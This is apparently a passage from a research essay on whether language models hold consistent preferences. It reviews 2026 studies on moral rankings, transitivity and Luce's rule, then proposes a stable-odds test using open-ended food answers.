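- In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the setting in which a model was deployed mattered much more than wording. It significantly changed decisions in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for a paraphrase.
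- *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each. A single ranking of values fitted 60% of the sets, but no model passed a test of transitivity on all 12.

Luce's rule requires more than a consistent ranking. If a language model picks a over b 60% of the time and b over c 70% of the time, the rule requires it to pick a over c 78% of the time. The wider family of choice models, which give each option a fixed utility and add independent, identically distributed noise, requires at least 70%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this weaker requirement on several sets of choices, and the language models failed it in nearly all cases. Their inconsistencies were too regular to be random noise around one ranking.

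All these experiments supplied the options, so none tested classes of open-ended answers. G. and Lindsey asked for a food, which is an open-ended request with no right answer, but they didn't vary the judge or the options.

A fuller test could build on that prompt. Suppose a model names pizza 50% of the time, sushi 30% and haggis 20%. The odds of sushi against haggis are 3 to 2, and they should stay close to that when the researcher rewords the request or uses a judge that puts "margherita" in its own class. They should also hold when the prompt asks for any food except pizza, so the model should then name sushi about 60% of the time and haggis about 40%. The prompt itself has to exclude pizza, because discarding the pizza answers afterwards preserves the odds automatically.

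Stable odds still wouldn't show that a model favours sushi, since it might name sushi more often only because people write about it more. If the model does favour sushi, it should also tend to pick sushi when choosing between ordering sushi and ordering haggis.
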